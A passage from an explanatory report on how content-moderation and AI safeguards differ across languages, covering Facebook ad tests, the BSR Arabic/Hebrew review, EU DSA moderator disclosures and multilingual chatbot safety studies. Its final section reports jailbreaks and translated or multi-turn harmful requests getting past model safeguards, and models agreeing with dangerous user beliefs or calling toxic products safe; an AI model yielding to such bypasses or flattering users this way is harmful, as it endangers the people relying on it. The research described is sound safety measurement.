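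For the Amharic test, described in *'Now is the time to kill'*, the Ethiopian researcher Dagim Afework Mekonnen supplied 12 of the worst posts he had collected. Equal numbers attacked the Amhara, the Oromo and the Tigrayans, and several amounted to calls for genocide. Facebook approved all 12 as ads. After Global Witness told the company, a spokesperson said that the ads "shouldn't have been approved in the first place". A week later the testers submitted two more, and Facebook approved both within hours.

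In a fuller reply, Meta said that it had invested heavily in Ethiopia, that both machines and people make mistakes, and that it can review ads again after they go live. It did not answer Global Witness about the Burmese test, but told the Associated Press that it had built a team of Burmese speakers and invested in technology for the language.

The Amharic result is hard to explain as bad luck. If Facebook's review had rejected even a quarter of such ads, the chance of all 12 getting through would have been about 3%. This calculation treats each ad as a separate trial, which is not quite right because all 12 were images of text on a plain background. A system that could not read Amharic in images would have missed them all. That would still be a failure of the safeguard, because Facebook had promised to check images too.

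The test is weaker evidence about ordinary posts. Global Witness argues that Facebook must be even worse at catching hate speech in those, since the company says it holds ads to a stricter standard. But users had reported all 12 of the original Amharic posts, and seven were no longer on Facebook by the time of the test. Reporting may have gotten some of them removed. The testers never let the ads go live, so users couldn't report them, and the testers couldn't measure how many Facebook would have caught later. They also submitted no harmless Amharic ads, so they couldn't measure over-enforcement.

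The results are even weaker evidence of a gap between languages. Global Witness repeated the test in other countries and collected the results in *Appeal to the Meta Oversight Board on widespread and repeated failures* (2023).

| Country and subject | Language | Ads submitted | Ads approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myanmar, hate speech | Burmese | 8 | 8 |
| Ethiopia, hate speech | Amharic | 12, then 2 | 12, then 2 |
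| Kenya, hate speech | Swahili | 10 | 10 |
| Kenya, hate speech | English | 10 | 10, after edits |
| Norway, mostly hate speech and disinformation | Norwegian | 9 | 9 |
| Norway, mostly hate speech and disinformation | English | 3 | 3 |
| United States, election disinformation | English | 10, twice | 3, then 2 |
| United States, election disinformation | Spanish | 10, twice | 2, then 5 |
| United States, death threats | English | 10 | 9 |
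| United States, death threats | Spanish | 10 | 6 |

In Kenya and Norway, Facebook approved the English ads as well. In the United States, it rejected some ads in both English and Spanish. It approved more death threats in English than in Spanish, but with ten ads in each language, the difference could be chance. Global Witness concluded that Meta put more effort into some countries than into others, whatever the language. This conclusion fits the country tiers, but the American ads were about different subjects, and Facebook may find false voting information easier to recognise than hate speech.

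Only the Kenyan test showed a possible language gap. Facebook at first rejected the English ads there for bad grammar and profanity, then approved them after the testers fixed both. It approved the Swahili ads unedited. Facebook therefore had a filter that worked in English but was absent or ineffective in Swahili, though even in English it caught the profanity and missed the calls for violence.

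Meta dismissed the American results as based on a very small sample. Global Witness replied that outsiders cannot submit many more ads, because they would need a large number of accounts, which Meta does not permit. Measuring a gap between languages would require submitting hundreds of equivalent ads in each language, from the same country and with harmless ads mixed in, a test Meta could run itself at any time.

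### Opposite errors in Arabic and Hebrew

The most direct comparison of moderation in two languages on Facebook covers the fighting between Israel and Hamas in May 2021. After the Oversight Board asked for an independent review of whether Meta moderated Arabic and Hebrew without bias, Meta commissioned BSR, the consultancy that had assessed the company's role in Myanmar. BSR had access to internal data and staff, and published its findings in September 2022.

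Facebook both over-enforced and under-enforced its rules in Arabic and Hebrew, but BSR found more over-enforcement in Arabic, even after adjusting for the number of speakers, and more under-enforcement in Hebrew. The obvious cause was that Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew, so its systems flagged far more Arabic posts before anyone reported them. Meta had also lost Hebrew-speaking staff and contractors in the weeks before the crisis. During the crisis, the number of cases rose as much as tenfold on peak days.

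Arabic speakers had more automated moderation, but it was not very accurate. Spoken Arabic varies a lot between countries, and Meta may have sent Palestinian posts to reviewers who did not know the dialect. Because those reviewers' decisions became training data, the classifier probably learned their mistakes. Hebrew is more uniform, and reviewers who speak it are likely to know the local context. A contractor also took #AlAqsa from a US government list that named the Al-Aqsa Brigade and added it to a block list. Facebook then hid the hashtag from search results, although people were using it to refer to the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of the holiest sites in Islam.

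American law explains another part of the difference. Meta must follow US rules on support for terrorist organisations, and the US list focuses disproportionately on Muslim groups. Meta's policy had no exception for praising such a group in its role as a government, so Palestinians in Gaza, which Hamas governs, could break the policy by discussing local politics. Even a perfectly accurate Arabic classifier would have removed those posts. BSR found no intentional bias at Meta, but it did find several cases of unintentional bias, in which policies that looked neutral affected Palestinian and Arabic-speaking users differently.

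BSR's evidence has a serious gap because nobody knew how many posts in each language broke the rules, so there was no baseline for how many Meta should have removed. BSR also judged Meta's data not good enough to publish in detail, and the report contains no error rates. The size of the errors is unknown, but their direction is fairly well supported because the data, individual cases and interviews all agreed on it.

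The two errors could also hurt the same person. Facebook might mistakenly remove a Palestinian's posts in Arabic while leaving up threats against her in Hebrew. Safety parity doesn't capture this well, because others may threaten someone in a language other than the one she writes in. In Ethiopia, too, a post in Amharic could endanger a Tigrinya speaker, so Facebook needed good safeguards in both languages to protect her.

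Meta launched a Hebrew classifier in 2022. For Arabic, it chose software that identifies the dialect instead of a separate classifier for each one (Meta, 2023). In November 2024, three and a half years after the crisis, it began sending Arabic posts to the reviewers most likely to understand them. In its final update, Meta counts 16 of BSR's 21 recommendations as fully implemented, but its definition of "complete" includes commitments it carried out only in part (Meta, 2025). The company expects the new routing to reduce errors but gives no figures. It also dropped a recommendation to track how much hate speech targets particular groups, such as Jews or Muslims, because it lacked the resources.

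### The case in Kenya

Meareg Amare was a professor of chemistry at Bahir Dar University in Ethiopia. In October 2021 a Facebook post identified him as Tigrayan and linked him to the TPLF. Other posts called him a snake. Some commenters complained that the posts were only warning him and urged people to act quickly. On 3 November, three weeks after the first post, a group of men followed him home from the university and shot him dead.

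His son, Abrham Meareg, sued Meta in Kenya's High Court in December 2022. His co-plaintiffs were Fisseha Tekle, a legal adviser at Amnesty International whom Facebook users had falsely accused of working for the TPLF, and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan organisation that defends the constitution. They allege that Facebook's algorithms amplified hateful posts during the war and that the company failed to remove them. They want Meta to pay into a $2.4 billion fund for victims, according to allAfrica's *Amnesty Welcomes Kenya Court Ruling Allowing $2.4b Lawsuit Against Meta*.

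The claim relies on the Kenyan constitution, including its guarantees of life, dignity and freedom from discrimination. Meta asked the court to strike out the claim. It argued that it was not registered in Kenya, that the constitution did not apply to harm suffered abroad by non-Kenyans, and that Facebook's terms of service sent such disputes to American courts. It also said that it had no staff in Kenya and that its moderation contractor there had stopped work in March 2023. But the contractor was still reviewing Facebook posts in Nairobi when the plaintiffs filed their case.

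Justice Mugambi rejected Meta's request on 3 April 2025. He held that the High Court had jurisdiction and that the disputed facts about Meta's links to Kenya should be decided at trial. He also found that the case raised constitutional questions important enough for a bench of at least three judges. Meta's lawyers then asked for permission to appeal, according to Amnesty International USA. Amnesty International has supported the case.

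One of those questions bears directly on unequal safeguards. In the Katiba Institute's summary, the judges are to decide whether there is "intentional algorithmic bias and discriminatory AI for different geographical regions". If "intentional" means that the plaintiffs must prove intent, evidence like BSR's on Arabic and Hebrew would not be enough, because BSR found that neutral policies and poor tools had caused the unequal treatment. *Tekle Fisseha Mengistu and Katiba Institute and 1 Others vs Global Witness* (2025), a summary by Columbia University's Global Freedom of Expression project, describes the question more broadly, as whether the systems show bias or discrimination across regions. (Despite that title, the defendant is Meta.) Both versions compare regions, so the plaintiffs could win on the treatment of Ethiopia without the court deciding what Meta owes to speakers of Amharic or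 Tigrinya elsewhere.

In November 2026, almost four years after the plaintiffs filed their claim, the case was still in its preliminary stages and the High Court had not ruled on whether Meta had violated anyone's rights. Gathimba reported on 11 November that the plaintiffs had asked to add new evidence and that the court was due to hear Meta's objections the next day. The truce in Tigray had meanwhile collapsed.

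## The Digital Services Act and social media, 2022 to 2026

Two months before Abrham Meareg sued Meta in Kenya, the European Parliament and Council of the European Union adopted the *Digital Services Act* (DSA, 2022), which deals directly with the languages of moderation. Germany's Network Enforcement Act of 2017, known as NetzDG, already required large social networks to act on complaints about illegal posts, and other member states were passing or considering their own laws. The DSA gives these diverging national laws as a reason for common rules. Under its recital 9, member states should not adopt or keep extra requirements on matters that the DSA covers, so for social networks it largely replaced laws like Germany's.

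### The DSA's provisions on language

The main provisions fall under three of the four kinds of duty described earlier.

| Kind of duty | Provision | What it asks of very large platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Article 42(2) | Figures on moderation staff, their linguistic expertise and the accuracy of automated tools, by official EU language |
| Risk assessment | Article 34(2), recital 84 | A yearly assessment that takes linguistic differences into account |
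| Staff and tools | Article 35, recitals 86 and 87 | Measures that fit the risks found, which may include more moderators |
| Equal results | None | Nothing |

Recitals explain the purpose of a law's articles but are not binding on their own. Recital 87 suggests that a platform could respond to a risk by adapting its moderation staff, their training and their local expertise. Recital 86 takes the company's economic capacity into account. X, formerly Twitter, had about 295,000 monthly users in Estonia in 2024, and it could argue that a full team of Estonian moderators would be disproportionate to that number. The DSA requires such measures to be "reasonable, proportionate and effective" but doesn't define the phrase. As the Oversight Board (2025) points out, this gives platforms and their auditors some latitude to interpret it.

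The duty to disclose also leaves platforms some leeway. DFRLab's *Learning more about platforms from the first Digital Services Act transparency disclosures* (2023) quotes the rule on staff figures, which platforms must break down by "each applicable official language of the Member States". A platform could argue that the word "applicable" lets it leave out a language in which it sees few posts. For the accuracy of automated tools, the law refers simply to "each official language".

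The best argument for parity under the DSA comes from its rules on fundamental rights. Platforms must assess the negative effects of their services on these rights, which include non-discrimination, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination based on language. If a platform's safeguards miss far more threats in Latvian than in German, the platform arguably has to treat the gap as a risk. Even on this reading, it must assess the gap and take reasonable measures to reduce it, but doesn't have to close it.

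A company's choice of languages also helps determine whether the DSA applies to it. Under recital 8, using a language common in a member state is one sign that a company is targeting that country. Translating an app into Estonian therefore gives regulators a reason to treat Estonia as one of the company's markets, but it does not oblige the company to meet any particular level of safety in Estonian.

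### How many moderators read each language

The largest platforms had to comply from late August 2023 and published their first figures that autumn. X (2023) reported 2,294 moderators worldwide, including one with professional proficiency in each of Dutch, Croatian, Latvian and Polish, and two in each of Bulgarian and Italian. It listed none for 13 of the EU's 24 official languages. The Dutch figure made headlines in the Netherlands, where Dutch News' *X has just one person proficient in Dutch on moderation team* (2023) compared it with 81 moderators for German and 52 for French.

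X explained that it had hired people who spoke the languages most common in the reports its moderators reviewed. But a language can have few reports even when there is a lot to report, as Facebook's experience in Myanmar had shown.

Other platforms covered far more languages. The table combines figures from INACH's *Overview of the latest transparency reports under the DSA*, which uses reports dated December 2024 to February 2025, with figures X published for April to September 2024. X listed its moderators' primary languages separately from any others they could work in.

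| Language | Meta | TikTok | YouTube | X, primary | X, secondary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 212 | 1,524 | 4,187 | 1,117 | Not listed |
| Spanish | 3,110 | 531 | 543 | 15 | 41 |
| German | 470 | 532 | 250 | 69 | 71 |
| Dutch | 154 | 99 | 53 | None | None |
| Polish | 112 | 146 | 230 | None | 1 |
| Danish | 39 | 15 | 19 | None | None |
| Latvian | 4 | 22 | 11 | None | 1 |
| Estonian | 6 | 17 | 10 | None | None |
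| Maltese | 1 | None | None | None | None |
| Irish | None | None | None | None | 1 |

TikTok and YouTube had no moderators for Maltese or Irish, and Meta had one for Maltese. Most people in Malta and Ireland also speak English, and many of them post in it, so these gaps may matter less. But no one on TikTok's moderation staff can read an abusive post in Maltese, and the author's ability to write in English does not help the target.

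The numbers are hard to compare across companies because each company counts differently. Meta's count of 212 moderators for English is far below its 3,110 for Spanish, partly because its Spanish and Portuguese teams also review posts from outside the EU. For the second half of 2025, Meta reported that all its moderators were proficient in English and that only 4% worked exclusively in it, according to Trujillo and colleagues. X also counted all 2,294 of its moderators as English speakers in 2023, but a year later it assigned each moderator one primary language. YouTube had another 5,747 people reviewing material that requires no language skills, such as nudity.

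These reports are useful for showing when a platform has no moderators for a language, but a number above zero is harder to interpret. X's moderators also handle posts from outside the EU, and its report doesn't give the hours that a moderator with Polish as a secondary language spends on Polish posts.

### The Commission's request to X

X's second report, published in March 2024, showed a smaller team. *Does X now have a lot fewer moderators than other apps*, a Social Media Today article, put the number of moderators at 1,849. The team covered seven official EU languages, down from 11. Euronews (2024) reported that Bulgarian, Croatian, Latvian and Polish were no longer on the list.

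The European Commission, which supervises the largest platforms, had been investigating X since December 2023 over its risk management and content moderation, among other things. On 8 May 2024 it gave X until 17 May to supply detailed information and internal documents about the cuts. The European Commission's *Commission requests information from X on decreasing content moderation resources* (2024) mentions the loss of almost 20% of the moderators and the loss of languages, but does not accuse X of breaking the law by making either cut. Since no article of the DSA sets a minimum number of languages, the Commission would have to show that X's measures as a whole were inadequate for the risks it had found.

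X's representative told Euronews that people had misread the change as non-compliance. He said the company had hired more staff for its "threat disruption team" and found automated tools more effective than people. That may be true for spam in English, but for Latvian it would depend on how well the tools work in that language, and a company needs Latvian speakers to test that.

X kept cutting moderators after the request. Its October 2024 report listed 1,275, 31% fewer than in the spring and 44% fewer than a year earlier. X still listed seven primary languages, but Bulgarian had returned and Dutch had gone, although X had 8.4 million monthly users in the Netherlands. It listed one person each for five secondary languages: Croatian, Latvian and Polish, which had returned, and Greek and Irish, which it had not listed in 2023. The earlier drop from 11 languages to seven may therefore have been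 partly a change in how X counted, though X didn't give Euronews this explanation. In X's October 2025 report, 13 of the EU's 24 official languages again had no moderator, native speaker or not, according to *Five Critical Lessons from Three Years of DSA Risk Assessments* by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), a civil society organisation in The Hague. X therefore covered 11 languages, as many as in its first report.

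The Commission adopted a decision against X under the DSA on 5 December 2025 (European Commission, *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025*, 2025) and opened a new formal investigation into the company on 26 January 2026 (eucrim, *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*). As far as is publicly known, it has not ruled on whether X broke the DSA by reducing its language coverage.

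### Moderators per post

Moderator counts alone make big languages look well served because they don't account for the large number of posts in those languages. Tonneau and colleagues, who ran the Twitter simulation described earlier, tried to correct for this in *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms*. They collected the moderator counts that six companies (Meta, TikTok, X, Snapchat, LinkedIn and, for YouTube, Google) had published under the DSA between summer 2023 and autumn 2024. They averaged the counts across each company's reports and counted zero moderators for any official language the company did not mention.

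The companies did not publish how much people post in each language, so the researchers estimated it for X and YouTube, the two platforms for which they had suitable data. They used 375 million tweets and a random sample of about 26,000 YouTube videos. A program identified the language of each item. Such programs make more mistakes in some languages than in others, so the researchers had native speakers label some of the material and used those labels to correct the estimates. They then divided the number of moderators in each language by its volume of content and compared the result with the figure for English.

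X had 7% to 9% as many moderators per post in Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic as in English. It had about as many moderators for Bulgarian as for Italian, although there were 78 times as many posts in Italian. Bulgarian therefore had more moderators per post than English, and German was the only other language that did. On YouTube, moderators per video in Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic averaged 55% of the English level, but most other EU languages had more moderators per video than English.

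The Bulgarian result shows a weakness of the measure. A language with two moderators and very few posts gets an excellent ratio, but its speakers have no protection when neither moderator is working. The English figure for X may also be too high. If the researchers took it unadjusted from X's 2023 report, they counted everyone who worked mainly in German or French as an English moderator. This probably doesn't explain much of the gap, because English was still the primary language of 88% of X's moderators in October 2024.

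Even an equal number of moderators per post would not make languages equally safe, because classifiers work less well in some languages, as the Twitter simulation showed for Arabic. The ratio of moderators to posts therefore probably understates the disadvantage of Arabic speakers on X. Posts in one language may also break the rules more often than posts in another, and no platform publishes an estimate of this difference.

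The study also estimated how many EU users live in a country whose national language has no moderator: about 16 million on X, 8 million on LinkedIn and 7 million on Snapchat. The number for X would be higher using its October 2024 list, which no longer included Dutch. The 12 countries whose national language was missing from that list had almost 22 million monthly X users, including people who were not logged in. Not all of these users depend on moderation in their national language. According to a summary of the study, the languages without moderators accounted for an average of 31% of tweets in the countries concerned. X offered its interface in Greek, Czech and Romanian while it had no moderators for them. It had moderators for Tagalog, a language of the Philippines, but no Tagalog interface.

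### What the accuracy figures measure

Much moderation is automated, so the accuracy of a platform's tools matters as well as the number of its moderators. For the first half of 2025, TikTok reported an accuracy of over 98% in every EU language. In the same period, users filed more than 3 million complaints about its decisions, and it restored the content in about 1.3 million cases, or 43%. ECNL compared the two figures and criticised TikTok for not discussing in its risk assessment why it had reversed so many decisions.

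Both figures can be correct because they describe different groups of decisions. Suppose a platform automatically removes 100 million posts, 2 million of them by mistake. If 3 million users appeal, including 1.3 million whose posts the platform wrongly removed, it will reverse 43% of the appealed decisions, even though 98% of all its decisions were correct. People who think they were treated unfairly are more likely to appeal, so appeals contain a larger share of mistakes than removals as a whole. The figures may also cover different kinds of decision, since ECNL acknowledges that people, rather than automated systems, may have removed some of the restored content.

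Neither figure shows how much harmful material the platform missed. Nobody appeals a decision that the platform never made, and accuracy can stay high even when a classifier misses nearly all harmful posts. Precision and recall are more informative. Precision is the share of flagged posts that break the rules, and recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the classifier flags. Low precision leads to over-enforcement, and low recall leads to under-enforcement.

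Since July 2025, EU rules have required platforms to report all three measures in a standard format, overall and for each official language. The first reports in this format appeared in February 2026 and covered the second half of 2025. The table gives the overall results that Trujillo and colleagues collected and how each company broke them down.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Breakdown |
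|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | 24 languages |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | 24 languages |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | 22 languages |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 7 languages |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | By country |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | By country |
| YouTube, except ads | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | By country |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | None |

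Facebook's figures show why accuracy is a poor measure of how well a classifier finds harmful posts. Suppose that 1,000 out of a million posts break the rules. With a recall of 52% and a precision of 96%, the classifier finds 520 of them, misses 480 and wrongly flags about 22 harmless posts. That is about 500 mistakes, so its accuracy is 99.95%, which rounds to 100%. Now suppose that in Estonian the same classifier finds only 100 of the 1,000 bad posts. It makes about 900 mistakes, and its accuracy is 99.91%, which also rounds to 100%. The classifier would miss almost twice as many harmful posts in Estonian, but the rounded accuracy would be the same for both languages. To find such gaps, a regulator would have to look at recall.

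Recall is the hardest of the three to measure, because a company has to take a random sample of posts, including unflagged ones, and have someone who reads the language judge each one. The companies also seem to be measuring different things. YouTube reported a recall of 0.15% for videos and comments, which would mean that its systems miss nearly every bad one, but 99.96% for advertisements. Trujillo and colleagues suspect a problem with how the figures were defined or compared, and X's suspiciously high 98.7% calls for the same caution. TikTok's overall accuracy fell from the 98% it had claimed for the first half of the year to 91.8%, but the reporting format also changed, so one can't tell whether its tools got worse.

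Half of the eight platforms gave no figures by language. Snapchat said it generally does not track the language of content and used the country instead. Country is a poor substitute for language in places like Belgium, which has three official languages, or for Russian speakers in Latvia. The study is inconsistent about LinkedIn, which it describes in one place as reporting by language and in another as reporting by country. In *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026), the European Commission welcomed the new reports because they make it easy to compare platforms on subjects such as scams and the protection of minors, but it did not mention comparisons between languages.

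Some older reports give more detail by language than the new totals do. In October 2024, X published appeals by language, including appeals against automatic decisions to make a post less visible because of "hateful conduct". Users appealed 6.3% of these decisions in Dutch, and X reversed 61.6% of the appealed ones. In English, users appealed 3.1% and X reversed 56.8%. Together, these rates mean that X reversed about 3.9% of all such decisions in Dutch, roughly twice the 1.8% in English. X listed no moderator who could read Dutch, so it is unclear who decided the Dutch appeals. A lack of moderators can't fully explain the gap, since German, with dozens of moderators, had a rate of about 3.6%. Differences in how readily people appeal may explain part of it.

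Outsiders could in principle work out such rates for every platform from the DSA Transparency Database, to which platforms must send a record of each decision to remove or restrict content. The eight social networks that Trujillo and colleagues studied sent 630 million records in the second half of 2025. But the records seldom give the language of the post. *Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, Van De Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024) found that only Google Shopping, Google Play and Booking.com, none of which is a social network, filled in that field.

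### Language in the risk assessments

The public disclosures contain only numbers. Platforms should explain those numbers in their yearly risk assessments, for instance by considering whether having no Danish moderators puts Danish users at greater risk. ECNL read three rounds of assessments, from 2023 to 2025, for Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. It found that none dealt adequately and systematically with the EU's linguistic and geographic diversity, although each was more than 100 pages long.

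TikTok came closest to addressing the point explicitly. In its 2025 assessment, it stated that "where the risks are localised or there are linguistic differences", it takes them into consideration, wording that closely follows recital 84 of the DSA. TikTok did not say which risks were localised or in which languages its tools were weaker. Its first assessment had contained case studies of only two countries, France and Spain, both of which have widely spoken languages.

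Facebook and Instagram acknowledged in their assessments, in nearly identical sentences, that moderation can go wrong because of "language/dialect limitations of human reviewers or classifiers". Meta already knew of this problem in Arabic, because BSR had described it. But the assessments mentioned it only as a possibility and gave no estimate of how often it had happened in the EU or to whom. Meta did have relevant figures, and a few months later it reported how its classifiers performed in all 24 official EU languages.

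None of the five platforms discussed languages that are widely spoken in the EU but not among its official languages, such as Arabic, Turkish, Ukrainian, Romani and Catalan. Platforms do not have to publish figures for these languages, but they do have to assess risks in them, because Article 34 refers to "linguistic aspects" in general. A platform that assessed only the official languages would overlook some of the people most exposed to hatred, including Roma and refugees from Ukraine and Syria.

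ECNL campaigns for stricter rules and concentrated on fundamental rights, so it may have given platforms less credit for what they wrote about language under other headings. It also had only the published versions of the assessments. The Commission can demand internal documents, as it did from X, and may know more about how platforms treat smaller languages. People who speak those languages, such as Danish or Romani, can read only the published versions.

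More guidance could come from the European Board for Digital Services, in which national regulators work with the Commission. The Board must publish a report each year on the most important risks and best practices for dealing with them. It adopted its second report on 1 July 2026 (European Board for Digital Services, 2026). The report is organised by type of harm and type of service, with separate parts on hate speech and non-discrimination but none on language. Its introduction is about the protection of minors. As in the first edition, the Board described what platforms do without calling any of it good or best practice, and it warned that nothing in the report is guidance on how to comply. It expects to identify best practices in later editions. Until it does, platforms and regulators have no official standard for judging whether, for example, ten Estonian moderators are enough.

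## Tests of AI models across languages, 2023 to 2026

Outsiders can test a chatbot's safeguards far more directly than a social network's, by sending it the same harmful requests in several languages and counting the harmful answers. Researchers who did this in 2023 found much weaker safeguards in low-resource languages. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 papers, cites one study in which GPT-4's safeguards failed 79% of the time in such languages and less than 15% of the time in high-resource ones. Leading models now do far better on that kind of test, but other tests have found gaps that it misses.

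### Direct requests for harmful content

Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *ROK-FORTRESS*, repeated one of the early experiments. The researchers work at Scale AI, an American AI data company, and at South Korea's AI Safety Institute. They used MultiJail, which *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) describes as a set of 315 harmful English requests that native speakers translated into nine other languages. They collected 81,900 answers from 13 models, which works out at two for each combination of request, language and model. They compared the unsafe response rate in three low-resource languages (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese) with that in four high-resource ones (English, Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese).

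| Model | Low-resource rate minus high-resource rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +17.4 |
| EXAONE 3.5 7.8B | +9.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | +8.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +2.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.3 |
| o4-mini | −0.5 |
| Llama 4 | −1.1 |
| Kimi K2 | −1.5 |
| Qwen 3 | −1.5 |

The gap has nearly disappeared for most of the leading models. It remains large for Mistral Large 3 and for two small models that people can run on their own computers. The paper states that all frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had gaps within one point, but its list, which is more specific, puts Gemini 3 Pro at 2.8.

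Across all 13 models, 24.5% of responses to harmful requests were unsafe in the low-resource languages and 22.2% in the high-resource ones. Lee and colleagues report that this difference of 2.3 points is not statistically significant (p = 0.24). The 81,900 answers aren't independent, because the same requests recur in every language and for every model. If they were, the difference would be more than six times its standard error. But a p-value of 0.24 is roughly what one would expect from 315 answers per language, so the test was too weak to rule out a small overall gap.

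Developers have had access to MultiJail since 2023 and may have trained their models on it or on similar requests. Onuoha and colleagues suspect that companies fixed the weakness that was easiest to measure. They cite a 2026 retest by Marx and Dunaiski in which commercial models resisted most single harmful requests in low-resource languages, but gave harmful answers in roughly 42% to 71% of attempts spread over several messages. Those rates show that the safeguards were weak in long conversations, but they show a language gap only if the English rates were lower.

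*AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) tested some newer models with 670 prompts in each of four languages, including English. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had a perfect safety score of 1.00 in English and across all four languages, so the test was too easy to reveal any gap they may have. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest drop, from 0.65 in English to 0.53 across all four. The second figure understates the drop because it includes the English prompts. The other three languages average 0.49, which is 0.16 below English. DeepSeek's two models were slightly safer on the full set than in English, and Mistral Large was about equally unsafe on both, with scores of 0.20 and 0.17.

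Results for open models, which anyone can download, vary so much that English tests are a poor guide to safety in other languages. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Olmo 3.1 32B gave no harmful answers to HarmBench, a common set of harmful requests, in English, but gave them 13.7% of the time after the requests were translated. Llama 3.3 70B, by contrast, was most vulnerable in English.

### Languages that only look safer

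A negative gap, such as Kimi K2's, can mean that a model protects speakers of low-resource languages a little better. It can also mean that the model understands less or refuses more in those languages.

*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) checks for the first of these possibilities by measuring how well each model understood its prompts. It covers six models in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Aya 101 appeared safer in Yoruba than in English, with a rate of harmful answers 35 percentage points lower, but it understood only 28% of the Yoruba prompts. GPT-4o mini's rate of harmful answers rose from 18% in English to 41% in Yoruba. For Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 32B, the rate was 15 points higher in Pidgin than in English. Gemini 2.0 Flash was the most consistent, with rates 7 points lower in Yoruba and 1 point lower in Pidgin than in English. All of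 these are older models, but companies often keep using cheaper, older models in their products after better ones come out.

The main experiment in ROK-FORTRESS shows how refusals complicate comparisons between languages. Lee and colleagues wrote or adapted 1,235 harmful requests about subjects such as weapons, terrorism and fraud, and paired each with a harmless request on a similar subject. Many of the harmful requests used jailbreaks, wording designed to get around a model's safeguards. Professional translators produced Korean versions. Answers from 14 models averaged 10 points lower in Korean than in English on a harm scale from 0 to 100 that gives more weight to more dangerous information.

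Some of this extra protection made the models less helpful to Korean users, because the models also refused more of the harmless requests in Korean, up to about twice as many as in English. But refusals don't explain all of the protection. Among answers in which a model had not refused, harm was still significantly lower in Korean for 12 of the 14 models.

The wording of the requests mattered as much as the language. The researchers had refined the English jailbreaks by trying them on American models, and a translation may lose the wording that made them work. To check this, they cut each request down to one or two plain sentences. Five closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still complied less often in Korean, by 4.5 points on average. Five open models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and Mistral Large 3, complied 6 points more often in Korean, although they had complied less often in Korean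 when the prompts were elaborate.

### Agreement with dangerous premises

Refusal tests measure whether a model will help someone do harm. A chatbot can also harm a user by agreeing with a dangerous belief, for example that a drug is safe to take every day. Researchers call excessive agreement with users sycophancy. In *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested six open models for it in 38 languages. They wrote 150 prompts on each of 33 topics, from entertainment to illegal activities, and translated them into every language, for a total of about 1.13 million test items across the six models.

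The models did not write answers. For each prompt, the researchers supplied one reply that agreed with the user and one that disagreed or refused, and calculated which reply the model found more likely. A language model assigns a probability to each token, a word or piece of a word, given everything before it. The score of a reply was the average logarithm of these probabilities:

score = (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) ÷ n

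Dividing by n, the number of tokens, keeps longer replies from scoring lower merely because of their length. An item counted as sycophantic if the agreeing reply scored higher. This method avoids having to judge garbled answers in languages a model writes badly.

| Model | High-resource languages (19) | Low-resource languages (14) | "Zero-shot" languages (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
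| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

The "zero-shot" languages, which include Burmese, Khmer and Lao, hardly appear in the data that developers use to train models to follow instructions. Models preferred the agreeing reply 11 to 36 percentage points more often in these languages than in high-resource languages. The gap was no smaller on dangerous topics. With Qwen 2.5, for example, it was 19.8 points on topics such as illegal activities and drug use, and 18.2 points on neutral ones.

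Shah and colleagues attribute the differences between languages to gaps in the training data and the way models split text into tokens. A model trained on little Khmer text breaks Khmer words into many fragments, and sycophancy tended to be higher in languages with more fragments per word. The results for Sarvam-M, whose developer designed it for Indian languages, fit this explanation. It did as well in the low-resource group, which includes Hindi and Tamil, as in high-resource languages, but failed badly in the "zero-shot" ones. A developer can therefore fix the gap, at least for the languages it chooses.

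Many of the results look more like confusion than the collusion with users that the study's title and wording suggest. A model that could not tell the two replies apart would prefer each about half the time, and the worst averages in the table are close to 50%. Confusion alone does not so easily explain the more extreme cases, such as rates above 70% on dangerous topics in Khmer and Lao, though the fixed agreeing replies may have used more predictable wording than the refusals. Either way, a model that can't distinguish a warning from encouragement in Burmese is a poor source of advice for Burmese speakers.

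How far this applies to ChatGPT or Claude is unknown. Shah and colleagues tested only open models because their method requires the probability of every token in a supplied reply, which the companies behind closed models do not provide. The models they tested had 7 to 24 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. They argue that people with slow internet connections are more likely to use such small models on their own devices. This is plausible, but they did not measure it.

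### Harm that depends on local culture

A test translated from English can miss what matters locally, as the tuberculosis example from India showed. Lemofouet and colleagues found this weakness throughout the research they reviewed. They describe a 2025 study in which GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, told Hausa speakers that toxic local products were safe for people.

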